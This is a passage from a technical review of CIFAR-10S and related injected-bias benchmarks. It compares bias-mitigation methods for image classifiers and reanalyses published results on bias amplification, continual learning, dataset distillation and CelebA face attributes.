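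The gray cat from the earlier example shows why adding the scores works. The gray classifier favors "dog" by 9 to 1. Since gray dogs outnumber gray cats by 19 to 1 in its training data, the shapes in the picture must favor "cat" by 19 to 9, or about 2.1 to 1. In the color classifier's training data, cats outnumber dogs by 19 to 1. If it gives the shapes the same weight, it favors "cat" by about 40 to 1.

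Adding the classifiers' activations multiplies their odds. The combined odds are 40 to 9 in favor of "cat", or about 4.5 to 1. The 19-to-1 preferences are in opposite directions, so they cancel, leaving only the evidence from the shapes, counted twice.

This cancellation is exact only because every CIFAR-10S class has the same skew. Suppose the groups were still equal overall, but one class had a skew of 95% and another 70%. Multiplying each class's share of color pictures by its share of gray ones gives 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the first and 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 for the second. The combined scores would then favor the less skewed class unless the researcher first corrected each classifier for its training frequencies. The usual CIFAR-10S design doesn't test for this problem.

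On color test images, the method reached 92.4%, recovering 3.4 of the four points lost to the skew. Wang and colleagues call this a partial success. The best method did slightly worse on color images than a model trained on a fully grayscale version of the training set, but that remedy works only for attributes that can be removed from an image.

### Other alterations and smaller training sets

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the cropped, low-resolution and ImageNet versions of the dataset. Mazumder and colleagues ran the same methods on L-CIFAR-10S, which has 5% of the training images. The table gives mean accuracy in percent.

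| Method | Gray | Cropped | 16 by 16 | 8 by 8 | ImageNet | Gray, 5% of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 88.5 | 89.2 | 85.6 | 73.7 | 79.4 | 41.6 |
| Oversampling | 89.1 | 90.1 | 85.4 | 72.7 | 78.6 | 51.7 |
| 20-way classifier, corrected | 90.3 | 91.6 | 88.5 | 77.3 | 81.5 | 41.4 |
| One classifier per group, added together | 92.0 | 93.0 | 90.2 | 79.9 | 83.5 | 58.8 |

Adding the two classifiers gave the best result in every column. Oversampling helped slightly when the groups looked similar, as with cropping, but lowered accuracy when they looked very different. Wang and colleagues traced the drop on the ImageNet version to the five classes with few ImageNet pictures, where the network had memorized those pictures. Replacing oversampling with a milder reweighting method brought accuracy back to 79.2%, about the same as plain training.

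With 5% of the images, oversampling helped much more, adding about ten points, while the corrected 20-way classifier did no better than plain training. The frequency correction still added four points, but the uncorrected classifier started from only 37.4%. This is probably because the 20-way classifier has to learn "gray cat" as a separate category from only 12 or 13 examples. The two separate classifiers have the same shortage of examples, but adding their scores lets predictions for gray images draw on what the color classifier has learned about cats.

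Mazumder and colleagues also proposed two additions that need no group labels. One is a self-supervised task, in which the network learns to give similar features to two randomly altered versions of a picture. The other is self-distillation, in which a second copy of the network learns to reproduce both the first one's predictions and the correct labels. Together they raised the accuracy of plain training on L-CIFAR-10S from 41.6% to 50.5% and lowered its mean bias score from 0.349 to 0.076.

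Combining these additions with the two separate classifiers raised accuracy from 58.8% to 65.9%. Self-distillation alone reached 60.1% and the self-supervised task alone 64.7%, so most of the improvement came from the self-supervised task. On the full CIFAR-10S, the combination reached 93.2% on color pictures, about the same as the all-gray network.

Mazumder and colleagues attribute these results to better general features, but randomly turning training pictures gray may be a more direct cause. They used SimSiam, a self-supervised method whose standard recipe includes this step. They say they kept its training settings, so their network probably trained on gray versions of many color pictures. That would weaken the injected correlation, and the benefit might not carry over to an attribute that random alterations leave unchanged.

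### Fair feature distillation

In knowledge distillation, a student network learns from the correct labels and from the outputs or features of a trained teacher network. Jung and colleagues asked whether a student could learn useful information from a biased teacher without learning its bias. Their version of CIFAR-10S has a skew of only 80%, so their scores are not comparable with those above.

They began with an idealized experiment. The teacher was their network trained on both versions of every picture, without any skew. The students all trained on the skewed dataset and learned to match the teacher's features, but the researchers changed which picture the teacher received:

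- the same picture as the student
- only the gray version
- only the color version
- both versions, with the student matching the average of the two sets of features

All four students were more accurate than a network trained on the skewed data without a teacher. But when the teacher received the same picture as the student, the gap between color and gray accuracy in the worst class stayed large. The other three arrangements reduced the gap considerably, and averaging the two versions worked best.

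An unbiased teacher was therefore not enough. If the teacher processes a gray picture when the student does, its features can still differ by group, and the student learns to copy the difference. Averaging the features of the color and gray versions weakens those that depend on color and keeps those the versions share. Jung and colleagues note that using only gray or only color versions also supplies the missing version of half the training pictures, which could itself reduce the bias.

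Real datasets don't contain both versions of every picture, so their method, MMD-based Fair Distillation (MFD), compares whole sets of features. For each class, it takes the teacher's features averaged over both groups as a target, and pulls the student's color features and gray features toward it. It adds this penalty to the usual training loss:

penalty = Σ D²(T(c), S(c, g))

The sum runs over all classes and groups. T(c) is the distribution of the teacher's features for class c, and S(c, g) is the distribution of the student's features for class c in group g. D is the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that is zero only when they are identical.

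If the color and gray features of a class are both close to the same target, they must also be close to each other. Jung and colleagues prove this, and for two groups their inequality becomes

D²(T(c), S(c, color)) + D²(T(c), S(c, gray)) ≥ ½ × D²(S(c, color), S(c, gray))

If MFD's penalty were zero, the color and gray features of each class would be indistinguishable, and any classifier using those features would satisfy equalized odds. MFD compares color and gray images only within a class, such as color cats with gray cats, so it also avoids a problem with adversarial training on skewed data, where removing color conflicts with recognizing the class.

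The results below are averages over four training runs. FitNet is a standard distillation method in which the student matches the teacher's features for the same picture.

| Method | Accuracy | Average equalized-odds difference | Maximum equalized-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (plain training) | 79.6% | 15.6 points | 31.3 points |
| FitNet | 81.7% | 14.8 points | 32.3 points |
| Oversampling | 82.7% | 3.3 points | 7.1 points |
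| Oversampling with FitNet | 81.7% | 10.4 points | 20.9 points |
| Adversarial training | 62.5% | 11.6 points | 23.1 points |
| MFD without a teacher | 82.5% | 3.0 points | 6.2 points |
| MFD | 82.8% | 2.7 points | 6.1 points |

FitNet made the student more accurate but hardly any fairer. Adding it to oversampling undid much of the improvement from oversampling, because the student was again trained to match a biased teacher.

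MFD includes oversampling, since it samples each combination of class and group equally often. Jung and colleagues conclude that MFD outperforms oversampling alone in both accuracy and fairness, but the evidence from CIFAR-10S is weak. The two methods' accuracies differ by less than 0.1 points, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.2. Their maximum differences are about one point apart, with standard deviations of 0.9 for MFD and 1.4 for oversampling.

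The teacher also seems to matter little here. The version without a teacher, which only pulls the color and gray features of each class together, did almost as well. When Jung and colleagues used teachers trained at different skews, the student's maximum difference stayed nearly the same. They take this as evidence that MFD can extract unbiased features even from a heavily biased teacher, but the same result would appear if the student gained little from the teacher. The teacher mattered more in their experiments on faces.

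Oversampling did much better here than in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. At a skew of 80%, each exception needs to appear only four times as often, compared with 19 times at 95%, so the network has less repetition to memorize. The two studies also used different networks and measures, so the skew may not fully explain the gap.

The adversarial method's apparent improvement in fairness probably comes entirely from one failed run. Its accuracy has a standard deviation of 30.3 points over four runs, which is what we would expect if three runs scored about 80% and one collapsed to 10%, the score for guessing. If the collapsed network gave every picture the same answer, it would have no gap between color and gray pictures, and the other three runs must have averaged about 15.5 points for the average difference and 30.8 for the maximum. Three runs at these values and one at zero would also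 reproduce the reported standard deviations almost exactly. The averages for the three runs are nearly the same as the teacher's.

### Tests of the same methods since 2025

Researchers still use CIFAR datasets with injected bias, but not always to compare the same kinds of method. For example, *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* uses CIFAR-10S to test ways of compressing a training set.

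*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* introduces CIFAR-10B, which merges the first five CIFAR-10 classes into one class and the last five into another. Random noise marks the group and appears in 20% of one class and 80% of the other.

The skew is the same 80% that Jung and colleagues used, but noise predicts the class much better because there are only two classes. Someone who knew only whether a training picture had noise could guess its class correctly 80% of the time, compared with 16% in the ten-class version, so scores on the two datasets are not comparable.

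In many older comparisons, researchers kept the main training settings fixed instead of tuning them for each method and dataset, which weakens their results. Tan and colleagues tuned the settings for plain training and for each mitigation method on seven datasets, not including CIFAR-10S, using more than 10,000 hours of GPU time. Many methods did not reliably beat well-tuned plain training. Separate classifiers per group, the approach that did best on CIFAR-10S, had lower average performance than plain training on six of the seven datasets. Tan and colleagues cite more than one design for this method, so the result may not apply to the version that adds the classifiers' scores together.

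Training a separate classifier for each group also depends on reliable group labels. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested this method on four datasets and found that even a small share of wrong group labels appeared to reduce its performance. The standard CIFAR-10S comparison cannot reveal this sensitivity because researchers convert the images to gray themselves and so know each image's group. On the four datasets, the method also improved results less than methods based on reweighting or resampling, the reverse of the order on CIFAR-10S.

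## What injected bias has shown about how models pick up and amplify bias

To compare mitigation methods, researchers keep the dataset the same and change the training. They can also vary the injected bias to learn when a model trained without mitigation comes to rely on it. Hall and colleagues did this to find out when a model's predictions are tied more closely to the group than the labels are.

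The experiments used yes-or-no versions of CIFAR-100 and Fashion MNIST, a collection of small gray pictures of clothing. In each, a random half of the classes counted as positive and the rest as negative. A picture's group depended on whether it had been inverted, as in a photographic negative. Inversion can be undone exactly, so unlike conversion to grayscale, it removes no information. It is also easy to detect. Networks trained to spot it were right on 100% of Fashion MNIST pictures and 96% of CIFAR-100 pictures.

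Hall and colleagues varied the skew from 50% (no skew) to 100%, gave the test set the same skew as the training set, and averaged the results over 20 random choices of the positive classes. Directional amplification was zero at 50% and positive at intermediate levels. At 100%, it returned to zero on Fashion MNIST and fell below zero on CIFAR-100.

The amplification values at the lowest and highest skews follow largely from the formula. With no skew, the model has no association to strengthen. With a skew of 80%, a model that relies only on the inversion raises the common class's share within each group from 80% to 100%, so amplification cannot exceed 0.20. The limit falls to 0.05 at a skew of 95% and to zero at 100%. At 100%, any mistake weakens the association. Networks sometimes misread the inversion on CIFAR-100, which probably explains the negative value there.

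The result in the middle of the skew range is therefore the informative one, because amplification there could have been positive or negative and was consistently positive. Since the limit on amplification shrinks as the skew rises, amplification can also be small at a high skew even if the model relies almost entirely on the group.

### The easier signal comes first

Hall and colleagues also tracked amplification in 50 networks over 500 training passes through CIFAR-100 at a skew of 80%. Amplification was strongest early on and declined as accuracy improved, though it rose slightly each time the researchers reduced the size of the training steps. The networks quickly became accurate on pictures that matched the usual pairing of class and inversion, but their accuracy on the exceptions started very low and improved slowly.

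Hall and colleagues suggest that the networks first classified pictures by whether they were inverted, which alone gives 80% accuracy at this skew, and learned to recognize the objects later. But the matching pictures outnumbered the exceptions four to one, so the networks might have learned them sooner just because they saw them more often.

Swapping the roles of class and group helps to separate these explanations. In this version, the networks were trained to detect whether a picture was inverted, and the kind of object became the group. Early in training, their predictions were less closely tied to the group than the labels were, though this dampening largely disappeared later. The matching pictures were still four times as common as the exceptions, so their number cannot be the whole explanation for the amplification seen before the swap.

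The swap compares only two cases, so Hall and colleagues next made the difficulty adjustable. They chose two CIFAR-10 classes for the model to tell apart and two others to serve as groups, then blended one picture of each kind:

mixed picture = η × group picture + (1 − η) × class picture

With η at 0.2, an image might show a clear airplane with a faint bird over it, while at 0.8 the bird dominates, though the correct answer is still "airplane". The researchers could set the skew separately from η. The networks dampened the bias when the group picture was faint. Amplification began to rise once η passed 0.5 and became positive at higher values.

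The same skew can lead to either result. Suppose the skew is 80%, and a model recognizes the class in 80% of pictures and has to guess in the rest.

| What the model can see when it has to guess | Its best guess | Common class's share of predictions within a group | Change from the true 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | Always the common class | 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 100% = 84% | +0.04 |
| Neither class nor group | Either class, equally often | 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74% | −0.06 |

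A model that can see the group amplifies the bias because always guessing the likelier class produces the most correct answers.

In this calculation, the difficulty of the class affects how much the bias changes, but whether it grows or shrinks depends on how often the model can recognize the group in pictures where it has to guess the class. At a skew of 80%, amplification begins when the model recognizes the group in more than 60% of those pictures. The blending experiment can't separate the two effects, because raising η makes the group clearer and the class fainter at the same time. Its results support the rule that models amplify bias when the group is easier to recognize than the class, but they don't establish the exact point at which amplification begins.

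CIFAR-10S is an extreme case under this rule, because a gray picture is much easier to detect than a cat or a truck.

Later theoretical work supports the idea that the easier signal comes first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyzes a simplified network with one misleading feature and one genuine feature. It proves that the network learns the misleading one faster at the start of training if

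β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c

The higher the skew α, the weaker the misleading feature can be and still be learned over the genuine one. At a skew of 80%, the misleading feature's strength, β_s, has to be about 1.7 times the genuine feature's strength, β_c, but at 95% it has to be only 1.1 times as great.

In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) study how the same early stage affects the minority. They prove that a model can train for a long time while learning little beyond the traits of the majority, and they give a lower bound on the extra training needed to get past this stage. Their result is consistent with Hall and colleagues' observation that models improve slowly on the exceptions.

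A network may still retain a misleading feature after bias amplification declines later in training. *Complexity Matters* (2024) used artificial data in which the researchers could set how complex the misleading feature was and how well it predicted the class. The networks learned the genuine features more slowly when the misleading ones were simpler or more predictive. They formed separate subnetworks for the two kinds of feature and kept the misleading features even after fully learning the genuine ones.

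The stages of learning also overlapped in some cases. This is a problem for mitigation methods that find exceptions to the shortcut by looking for pictures a network gets wrong early in training, because they assume the network learns the shortcut before the genuine features.

### Model size and the amount of data

Hall and colleagues varied the depth of their CIFAR-100 networks from 8 to 110 layers and the width from 4 to 64 channels in the first layer. They separately varied weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Whether they changed depth, width or weight decay, bias amplification was lowest at intermediate capacity and higher at both extremes.

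They suggest a different cause for each side of the V. A small network can extract only simple features, so it relies on the inversion. A large network can also extract complex features, and may use the inversion to become more confident in answers it already favors. Larger networks were more overconfident, but overconfidence was only weakly related to amplification. Among the smaller networks, amplification fell as overconfidence rose.

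Accuracy kept improving as networks got deeper and wider, past the point where they amplified bias least. Accuracy was highest with a weight decay of 0.00019, and amplification was lowest at 0.00052. Engineers could measure amplification as well as accuracy when they tune these settings, but they would need to know the group of each picture used for the comparison.

When Hall and colleagues trained on between 10% and 100% of CIFAR-100, bias amplification was highest at intermediate training set sizes. They attribute the low amplification on very small sets to overfitting, in which networks learn accidental patterns instead of the injected bias.

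This result does not necessarily contradict that of Mazumder and colleagues, whose network relied much more on color when they kept only 5% of CIFAR-10S. A network can rely more on color while its predictions remain less skewed than the training data. The two studies also used different tasks and skews, so comparing them cannot show whether overfitting has the same effect in both.

Theoretical work can use "amplification" in yet another sense. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) uses a simplified regression model to calculate how the gap in test error between two groups depends on the numbers of parameters, features and training examples. It finds that amplification can occur even when the groups are equal in size. This is compatible with Hall and colleagues' finding of zero amplification without skew, because they measured how closely predictions follow the group rather than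 how large the errors are.

### Better training and a higher bias score

Hassanpour, Zarei and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Generalization Techniques on the Interplay Among Privacy, Utility*, found that more accurate models depended more on a misleading clue in CIFAR-10S and CIFAR-100S. They added six improvements to a basic training procedure one after another, including a better batch size, several altered copies of each picture, and averaging of the network's weights over the course of training.

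They also trained networks with differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing any one training picture can change the probability of any outcome only slightly. In practice, training adds random noise to each adjustment of the network.

| Dataset | Privacy | Accuracy on color images | Mean bias score | Mistakes that follow the skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10S | No | 67.3% → 86.8% | 0.01 → 0.09 | 3% → 68% |
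| CIFAR-10S | Yes | 53.8% → 65.4% | 0.04 → 0.15 | 9% → 43% |
| CIFAR-100S | No | 57.9% → 72.1% | 0.11 → 0.21 | 26% → 75% |
| CIFAR-100S | Yes | 19.4% → 37.2% | 0.10 → 0.27 | 12% → 43% |

The arrows run from the basic procedure to the one with all six improvements. The scores come from the paper's tables, two of which give 0.21 as the final score for CIFAR-100S without privacy, although the paper's text gives 0.27.

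The last column gives the minimum share of mistakes on color images in which the network put an image from a gray-majority class into a color-majority one, calculated as for the plainly trained network of Wang and colleagues. For the improved CIFAR-10S network without privacy, a score of 0.09 means that at least 900 of the 1,320 mistakes on color images were of this kind.

These shares help in comparing models of unequal accuracy. A weak model makes more mistakes, which leaves more room for a high bias score, but the weak models in this study had lower scores, so a lack of room cannot explain the increase. The shares also complicate the comparison between training with and without privacy, because after all the improvements the private networks had higher bias scores but a smaller share of their mistakes followed the skew.

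Networks trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 images with the basic procedure and no privacy reached 71.1% accuracy, so the skew in CIFAR-10S lowered accuracy on color images by 3.8 points. With all the improvements, the skew lowered it by 5.5 points. On CIFAR-100S, the drop grew from 9.7 to 19.0 points. These larger drops also support the conclusion that the improved networks relied more on color.

The same check fails for the basic private network, which reached 53.8% when trained on CIFAR-10S but only 49.5% when trained on ordinary CIFAR-10. A misleading skew should not improve a network, so other differences between the training runs may have shifted the results by several points.

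The improvements themselves may not have caused the bias. The ResNet-18 that Wang and colleagues trained without this set of techniques had similar accuracy and a mean bias score of 0.074. A score near 0.09 may therefore be normal for a well-trained network on CIFAR-10S, and the basic network's 0.01 may be the unusual result.

That low score of 0.01 is also hard to reconcile with the rule that models learn the easier signal first. By that rule, a network that struggles to recognize objects should depend more on color. The network trained by Mazumder and colleagues did, and it scored 0.349. Both networks were weak, so accuracy alone does not predict the bias score.

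Hassanpour and colleagues also tested each technique separately. Group normalization, which rescales a network's internal values for each picture, raised the average accuracy on CIFAR-10S only from 66.3% to 66.7%, while the bias score rose from 0.01 to 0.03. This hints that better accuracy doesn't fully explain the rise in bias, but both scores are too close to zero to be sure. A stronger test would stop the improved training as soon as the network reached the basic network's accuracy, then compare the two networks' bias scores.

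Comparisons between the two datasets are weaker still, because only the CIFAR-100S network was pretrained on ImageNet, which could change whether color or shape was easier to use. This doesn't affect the rise within each dataset, since the basic and improved networks had the same starting point.

In another experiment, Hassanpour and colleagues used a model's outputs to find the pictures that were easiest to identify as part of its training set, then removed them. They did this three times, removing 5,000 pictures in each round and then training a new network. Accuracy fell and bias rose.

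One possible reason is that the removed pictures included many exceptions, which a network tends to memorize. CIFAR-10S has only 2,500 exceptions. If 1,000 of the first 5,000 removed pictures were exceptions, the skew of the remaining data would rise from 95% to 96.7%. Cleaning a dataset of its most unusual pictures could therefore unintentionally strengthen a misleading pattern.

### Bias that moves between tasks

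A model can also carry over a bias from earlier training. Lee and colleagues studied this with Split CIFAR-100S, whose tasks share the layers that compute features. Each task has its own final layer for choosing among its ten classes.

One experiment trained a network on two tasks in sequence. The first task had either no color skew or a 99% skew, and the second had none. After the skewed first task, switching a picture between color and gray caused more mistakes on the second task than after the unskewed one, even though color did not predict the class in the second task. The effect was larger with methods that did more to protect the network's earlier knowledge.

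Bias also transferred backward, from a later task to an earlier one. When the first task had no skew and the second had a strong one, training on the second made predictions for the first more sensitive to color. This effect was largest with fine-tuning, which trains on the new task and lets that training overwrite what the network learned earlier. PackNet, which freezes the weights used for earlier tasks, prevents backward transfer completely because its predictions for those tasks never change.

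A network can carry over a tendency to compute different features for color and gray pictures, even though the two tasks have different classes and a rule such as "gray pictures are usually trucks" no longer applies. Lee and colleagues measured how similar these features were for the color and gray versions of the test pictures in the second task. The similarity fell as the skew of the first task increased and as the method protected old knowledge more strongly.

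The effect lasted through longer sequences of tasks. Bias from the first of ten tasks was still measurable on the tenth, although the other nine had no skew. In sequences of five tasks, sensitivity to color on the last task increased with the number of earlier tasks that had a skew of about 79%. Accuracy was roughly equal across the conditions, so weaker models do not explain the difference.

Comparisons between different training methods are less clean. The table gives averages over ten tasks with random skews.

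| Method | Accuracy | Bias-flipped misclassification rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 19.5% | 52.0% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 59.6% | 28.0% |
| Learning without Forgetting, with Group DRO | 59.4% | 23.4% |
| Experience replay, 2,000 stored pictures | 60.8% | 25.5% |
| Experience replay, with balanced retraining | 65.0% | 17.6% |

After fine-tuning, the network could barely do most of the tasks, and a network that performs this poorly may change its answer after almost any alteration. Its rate of 52.0% is therefore poor evidence that it learned a color bias.

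The two versions of experience replay, which repeats stored pictures from earlier tasks, are a better comparison. Lee and colleagues' method, Group-class Balanced Greedy Sampling, stores equal numbers of color and gray pictures from each class and uses them to retrain only the final layers. With the same number of stored pictures, it improved accuracy and the flipped rate.

The gain from retraining only the final layers suggests that the network had already learned useful object features but was not weighting them well. This is consistent with the separate subnetworks reported in *Complexity Matters*. Lee and colleagues caution that the features may still be biased after retraining, so a later task could pick up the same dependence on color.

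Removing the bias after each task has a drawback. Applying Group DRO to a biased second task reduced the bias but also lowered accuracy on the first task.

Later work supports the concern about learning in sequence. *Where is the Truth?* (2024) derives conditions under which a model can easily ignore misleading correlations if it trains on all the tasks together, but finds them much harder to avoid if the tasks arrive one at a time. Training on all the tasks together can expose a correlation that holds in one task but fails in another, while a model that learns them in order may already rely on the correlation before it reaches the task where it fails. In *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning*, Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues (2025) likewise found that overlooked bias can seriously impair continual learning by encouraging shortcuts.

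### Compressing a biased training set

Dataset distillation replaces a large training set with a few artificial images per class, made so that a network trained on them behaves much like one trained on the original set. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* examines whether distillation also preserves the original set's bias, using CIFAR-10S with a skew of 90%.

Dataset distillation usually made the bias worse. In tests of four standard distillation methods with 10, 50 and 100 pictures per class, the maximum equalized-odds difference was larger than with the full dataset in 11 of the 12 combinations. The results below are for distribution matching, which makes the average features of the artificial pictures match those of the real ones.

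| Pictures per class | Accuracy | Maximum equalized-odds difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4% | 17.2 points |
| 3 | 31.1% | 47.6 points |
| 5 | 34.0% | 51.0 points |
| 10 | 37.2% | 56.3 points |
| 50 | 45.3% | 73.2 points |
| 100 | 45.4% | 82.9 points |
| 5,000 (full dataset) | 69.7% | 49.0 points |

With 50 pictures per class, the average difference was 52.3 points. If every class did better on its majority group, this means the network recognized about 71% of the pictures that matched the skew and 19% of those that did not.

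The paper's CIFAR-10S results mostly contradict its claim that bias intensifies as the number of distilled pictures falls. All four methods had a smaller difference with 10 pictures per class than with 100. Very small sets also produce weak networks, which have less room for a difference, so the low figure for one picture per class is no reason to prefer extreme compression.

The likely source of the added bias is the average that distillation tries to match. In a class with a skew of 90%, the average features are

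target = 0.9 × majority average + 0.1 × minority average

The target is therefore nine times as far from the minority average as from the majority average. The synthetic images mostly represent the majority group, so a network trained on them has little information about the minority.

The paper's method, COBRA, gives both groups equal weight, which places the target halfway between them. With 100 pictures per class, it reduced the maximum difference from 82.9 to 9.4 points and raised accuracy from 45.4% to 62.4%. Since both sets had the same number of pictures, small size alone cannot explain the bias.

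The difference might also grow because the pictures are harder to classify. To test this, the researchers added a constant color shift to one group. A network can learn to ignore such a shift without losing information about the object. As they made the shift stronger, a network trained on the full dataset stayed at about 72% accuracy, with a difference of 51 to 52 points, so the shift had not made the original task harder. With distribution matching and 10 pictures per class, the difference grew from 61.0 to 68.2 points, and this growth must have come from the distillation.

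The timing of the bias correction also mattered. With 10 pictures per class, distribution matching produced a difference of 56.3 points. Giving the groups equal weight in the loss during distillation reduced it to 25.6, close to COBRA's 20.2. Using a fairness method only when training the final network lowered accuracy from 37.2% to 33.1% and reduced the difference only to 50.2, probably because most of the information about the smaller group was already gone.

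## Whether the results hold on other datasets and under other test procedures

Most of the findings so far come from small images in which researchers created the bias themselves. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their CIFAR-10S findings might not carry over to other data, so they repeated their comparison of mitigation methods on other versions of the CIFAR images and then on photographs of faces.

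### Other versions of the CIFAR pictures

A skew of 95% is high compared with the 80% average in CelebA, the face dataset Wang and colleagues used next. They therefore varied the skew of CIFAR-10S and compared plain training with the method that had done best at 95%, which trains one classifier per group and adds their scores. The per-group classifiers consistently did better, but their advantage was much larger at high skews.

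They also stayed ahead when other alterations replaced the conversion to grayscale. With ImageNet photographs, they beat plain training by 4.1 points, well outside the error margins of 0.3 and 0.4 points. Oversampling did slightly worse than plain training, and the two kinds of adversarial training again did worse too, with 74.1% and 73.1% compared with 79.4% for plain training.

The per-group classifiers made about 35% fewer mistakes than the plain network on the cropped version, 30% fewer on the grayscale version, and 20% fewer on the ImageNet version. By this measure, the method helped least on the ImageNet version, where the difference between groups is the most realistic.

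All of these tests use the same ten classes and the same kind of network, so they differ only slightly from the original experiment.

### Face attributes in CelebA

CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, each labeled for 40 attributes, such as smiling, wavy hair and baldness. Wang and colleagues trained networks to recognize 39 of them and used the remaining one, "Male", to define the groups. Of the 39 attributes, 21 are more common among the women and 18 among the men.

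The task differs from CIFAR-10S in several ways. A face can have many attributes at once, so the network answers 39 yes-or-no questions instead of choosing one class. The network was also larger, a ResNet-50 that had already trained on ImageNet. And CelebA has no matched pairs of test images, so the researchers balanced the test with weights. If an attribute appears in N_w images of women and N_m images of men, the weights for those images are

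weight of each woman's image = (N_w + N_m) / (2 × N_w)

weight of each man's image = (N_w + N_m) / (2 × N_m)

If the images with the attribute show 80 women and 20 men, each image of a woman gets a weight of 0.625 and each image of a man a weight of 2.5, so both groups add up to 50 and count equally. The weights do not balance the images without the attribute, or make the photographs of men and women alike in other respects.

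The main score was weighted mean average precision (mAP), which is high when a network ranks faces with an attribute above faces without it. Wang and colleagues left out five attributes, including goatees, mustaches and neckties, because the data did not include both men and women with and without each one. The test therefore excludes some of the most extreme gender skews.

The table shows how many points each method scored above or below plain training, measured by accuracy on the CIFAR datasets and by weighted mAP on CelebA.

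| Method | CIFAR-10S | CIFAR with ImageNet photographs | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training (score) | 88.5 | 79.4 | 74.7 |
| Adversarial, uniform confusion | −4.7 | −5.3 | −2.8 |
| Class and group predicted together, uncorrected | −1.2 | Not reported | −0.9 |
| One classifier per group, matching group only | +0.4 | Not reported | −0.9 |
| One classifier per group, added together | +3.5 | +4.1 | +1.6 |
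| Oversampling | +0.6 | −0.8 | +2.9 |

Adversarial training came last again, at 71.9, even though Wang and colleagues searched extensively for good settings. Adding the scores of per-group classifiers again beat plain training, at 76.3. But oversampling, which had barely helped on CIFAR-10S, was the best method, at 77.6. It also had the lowest bias amplification, −0.061, compared with −0.035 for the per-group classifiers and 0.010 for plain training. The negative values mean that oversampling and the per-group classifiers divided their positive predictions more evenly between men and women than the labels do.

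The CelebA comparison omits the correction for training frequencies, the second-best method on CIFAR-10S. The correction needs outputs that work as probabilities, and Wang and colleagues did not interpret the separate yes-or-no outputs that way.

"Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition" explains that oversampling works well on CelebA because the groups look fairly similar, the skew is lower and the dataset is large, so the network is less likely to memorize the repeated pictures. Oversampling also worked for Jung and colleagues, which supports this explanation because their version of CIFAR-10S has the same 80% skew as the average CelebA attribute. The change in how the methods rank may therefore have more to do with the 95% skew of the original benchmark than with its artificial pictures.

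The size of oversampling's lead on CelebA is uncertain. Wang and colleagues averaged their CIFAR results over five training runs but not their CelebA results, so the 1.3-point gap between the two best methods has no error margin.

On the CelebA validation images, per-group classifiers improved results on 24 of the 34 attributes, including every attribute with a gender skew above 80%, such as baldness. The improvement tended to be larger for more skewed attributes, with a correlation of 0.709, so skew statistically accounts for about half of the variation in improvement.

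Attributes also differ in how common and how visible they are, so the correlation between skew and improvement does not by itself show that skew caused the improvement. The CIFAR experiment makes that explanation more likely, because the researchers changed only the skew. But the per-group classifiers had an advantage on CIFAR even at low skews, whereas ten CelebA attributes did not improve. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because each classifier has fewer examples to learn from, and when the skew is small, that disadvantage outweighs the benefit of separate classifiers.

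### Later checks on real data

Two later teams also used CelebA to check their findings from datasets with injected bias. In *The Impact of Generalization Techniques*, Hassanpour and colleagues tested most of the training improvements that had raised both accuracy and bias on CIFAR-10S and CIFAR-100S, and found that they raised both on CelebA's face images too.

| Training on CelebA | Weighted mAP | Bias amplification |
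|---|---|---|
| Basic | 74.3 → 77.8 | 0.011 → 0.019 |
| With differential privacy | 54.6 → 66.1 | 0.013 → 0.024 |

The effect is in the same direction but small. For an attribute that appears with women 80% of the time, amplification of 0.011 would mean women receive 81.1% of the positive predictions, and 0.019 would mean 81.9%.

The improved network's mAP of 77.8 is also slightly higher than Wang and colleagues' 77.6 with oversampling, although one model amplified the gender skew and the other reduced it. The two teams used different networks, so these scores can't establish which method is better. But the comparison shows that a higher weighted mAP can come from better recognition in general, as higher accuracy can on CIFAR-10S.

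The other check only partly reproduced the original result. Lee and colleagues had found on Split CIFAR-100S that a network trained on a skewed task carries its bias into the next task. They repeated the experiment on CelebA, where the network had to tell whether a face was young and the groups were defined by gender. The bias from the first task did not always persist with simple fine-tuning, but it did carry over with methods that protect what a network has already learned.

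Lee and colleagues suggest that networks forget some kinds of bias more easily than others. Task design could also matter. In both CelebA tasks, the network predicts whether a face is young, so unskewed training on the second may directly correct a rule learned in the first. Each task in Split CIFAR-100S has different classes, which makes such a correction less direct.

Transfer in the other direction, from a later task to an earlier one, appeared on both Split CIFAR-100S and CelebA, but not in a third test that used ImageNet photographs and watermarks. In that test, the network had to choose among the classes of both tasks and tended to pick classes from the newer task, which may have hidden any effect of the watermark.

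*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) also found similar trends in artificial and collected data, in a comparison that extended beyond image recognition. The researchers trained about 3,000 models on two datasets. One consists of handwritten digits on red or blue backgrounds, and the model must tell even numbers from odd. The other, Adult, contains records about real people. The model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the groups are defined by age. The researchers could not change anyone's age, so they moved the cutoff between "young" and "old" until the groups had roughly the proportions they wanted.

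When Reddy and colleagues reduced one group from half of the training data to 1%, that group's accuracy and the fairness scores fell on both datasets. This happened with every model, including those with bias mitigation. But they were comparing trends, and a trend can hold on two datasets even if a different mitigation method works best on each.

### How far benchmarks agree about methods

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) examined whether different datasets favor the same methods. They first compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 training methods. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Results on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with those on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass or water. The best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst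 on NICO++.

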